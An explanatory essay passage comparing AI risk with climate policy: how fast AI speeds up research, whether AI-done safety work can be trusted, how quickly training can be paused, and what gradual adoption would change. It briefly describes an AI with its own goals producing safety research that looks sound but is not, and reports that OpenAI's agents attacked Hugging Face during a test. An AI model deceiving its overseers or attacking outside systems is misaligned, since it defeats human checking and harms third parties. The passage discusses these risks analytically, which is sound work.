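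Some of this help already exists. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent at monitoring the training of a model to 35 percent at starting the training and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research.

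Safety research may be among the harder kinds of research to hand over to AI. Developers can train AI on mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to check whether a research direction was a good choice or whether a safety test measures the right thing. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also stresses how fast the models are improving, so this weakness may not last.

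If it does last for a while, AI could speed up the danger more than the protection. In the earlier example, a dangerous system was ten years away and a protection against it took eight. If human judgement makes up half of the work on the protection but only a tenth of the work on the system, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the protection takes 4.4 years and the dangerous system arrives in 1.9. These shares are invented, and moving people to safety research would narrow the gap. OpenAI's documented work on safety grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly because existing researchers moved into it.

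People must also be able to trust the AI that does the work. A system with goals of its own could produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, and people who rely on it because they can't do the research themselves would struggle to notice. Lifland and colleagues think developers are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher trustworthy, and that using an untrustworthy one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. So at least one protection, a way to check the AI's work, has to be in place before people rely on its help. The case for deferring safety research is strong when AI can do the research and people can check it, but it can't justify deferring research on how to check.

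### How quickly people can stop

The most favourable difference between AI and climate change is that AI development can be stopped quickly. An energy system takes decades to change, but a company can stop training an AI model in a day. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Shutting down a country's coal-fired power stations for that long would have cut off the electricity.

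In Ha-Duong and colleagues' formula, the transition cost rises with D, the time the system takes to change. If D is a few weeks instead of 50 years, this cost almost disappears, and most of the remaining cost is the value of postponed benefits. Waiting for better evidence before stopping is then far more reasonable than it was for carbon emissions, as long as the evidence arrives while stopping still works.

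A two-week pause at one company is weak evidence that everyone could stop for a year. A company that stops bears the loss while its rivals share the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to stop first. Countries face the same problem with cutting emissions. A pause in training also does nothing about copies of a dangerous model that people already have.

Bostrom compares three ways to pause AI development. A leading developer can pause while it is ahead, which needs no new law and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government can impose a moratorium, but it might exempt the military or never lift the ban. An international agreement would cover more developers, but governments would have to detect cheating, and the system for doing so could become oppressive. Among other risks, he notes that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may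 refuse a later one that would have mattered.

Unlike a pause in emissions, a pause in AI training can also increase later risk. A year without emissions leaves the planet cooler than it would have been. But if companies keep building chips and improving their methods during a year without training, progress may be faster and more dangerous when training resumes.

Developers who want to slow down together also need a way to compare their speeds. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text during the first stage of training, and has proposed them as a shared measure. Governments would also need inspectors and some agreement on what counts as stopping. These institutions take years to set up and develop more slowly than AI, so they are useful only if people build them before the emergency.

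### If AI spreads gradually

All this assumes that AI will change the world within years. New technologies usually spread slowly, because companies have to reorganize their work to benefit from them. Jones cites research suggesting that AI could at first slow growth for this reason, as electricity and information technology may have done.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes an empirical case for slower progress. He argues that the best-known forecasts rely on tests made up of tidy tasks, while real work is much messier. Some of those forecasts imply that in 2027 AI should be able to do tasks that would take a person years, but data from inside OpenAI and Google show it doing far shorter tasks. Counting only tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time, Naam finds that task length grew much more slowly between June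 and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

This is strong evidence about present ability, since an agent that fails more than half the time at three-hour research tasks can't yet replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. The agents may have attempted different kinds of work in March and October, so neither side should rely too heavily on these figures.

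If Naam is right, much of the climate analogy returns. Suppose that AI raises growth from 2 percent to 3 percent, rather than to 30 percent, and that serious harm is 30 years away. With δ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, a dollar lost in 30 years counts for 19 cents today, so descendants' wealth is again a substantial reason to leave repairable damage to them. Stern's discount rate and his critics' would again give answers that differ by a factor of four. Many of the people who would benefit from protection are too young to pay for it now, or not yet born. Regulators would also have time to introduce AI in one industry after another, as Acemoglu and Lensman propose.

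But slow adoption by businesses doesn't guarantee slow development. A company could build a dangerous system while most offices were still learning to use the previous one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the attack didn't depend on businesses adopting them. If adoption is slow, the climate analogy would still hold for unemployment and most other harms that spread with the use of AI. But how soon a disaster could begin inside a developer's own computers depends on the speed of research, which METR found had roughly doubled at Anthropic.
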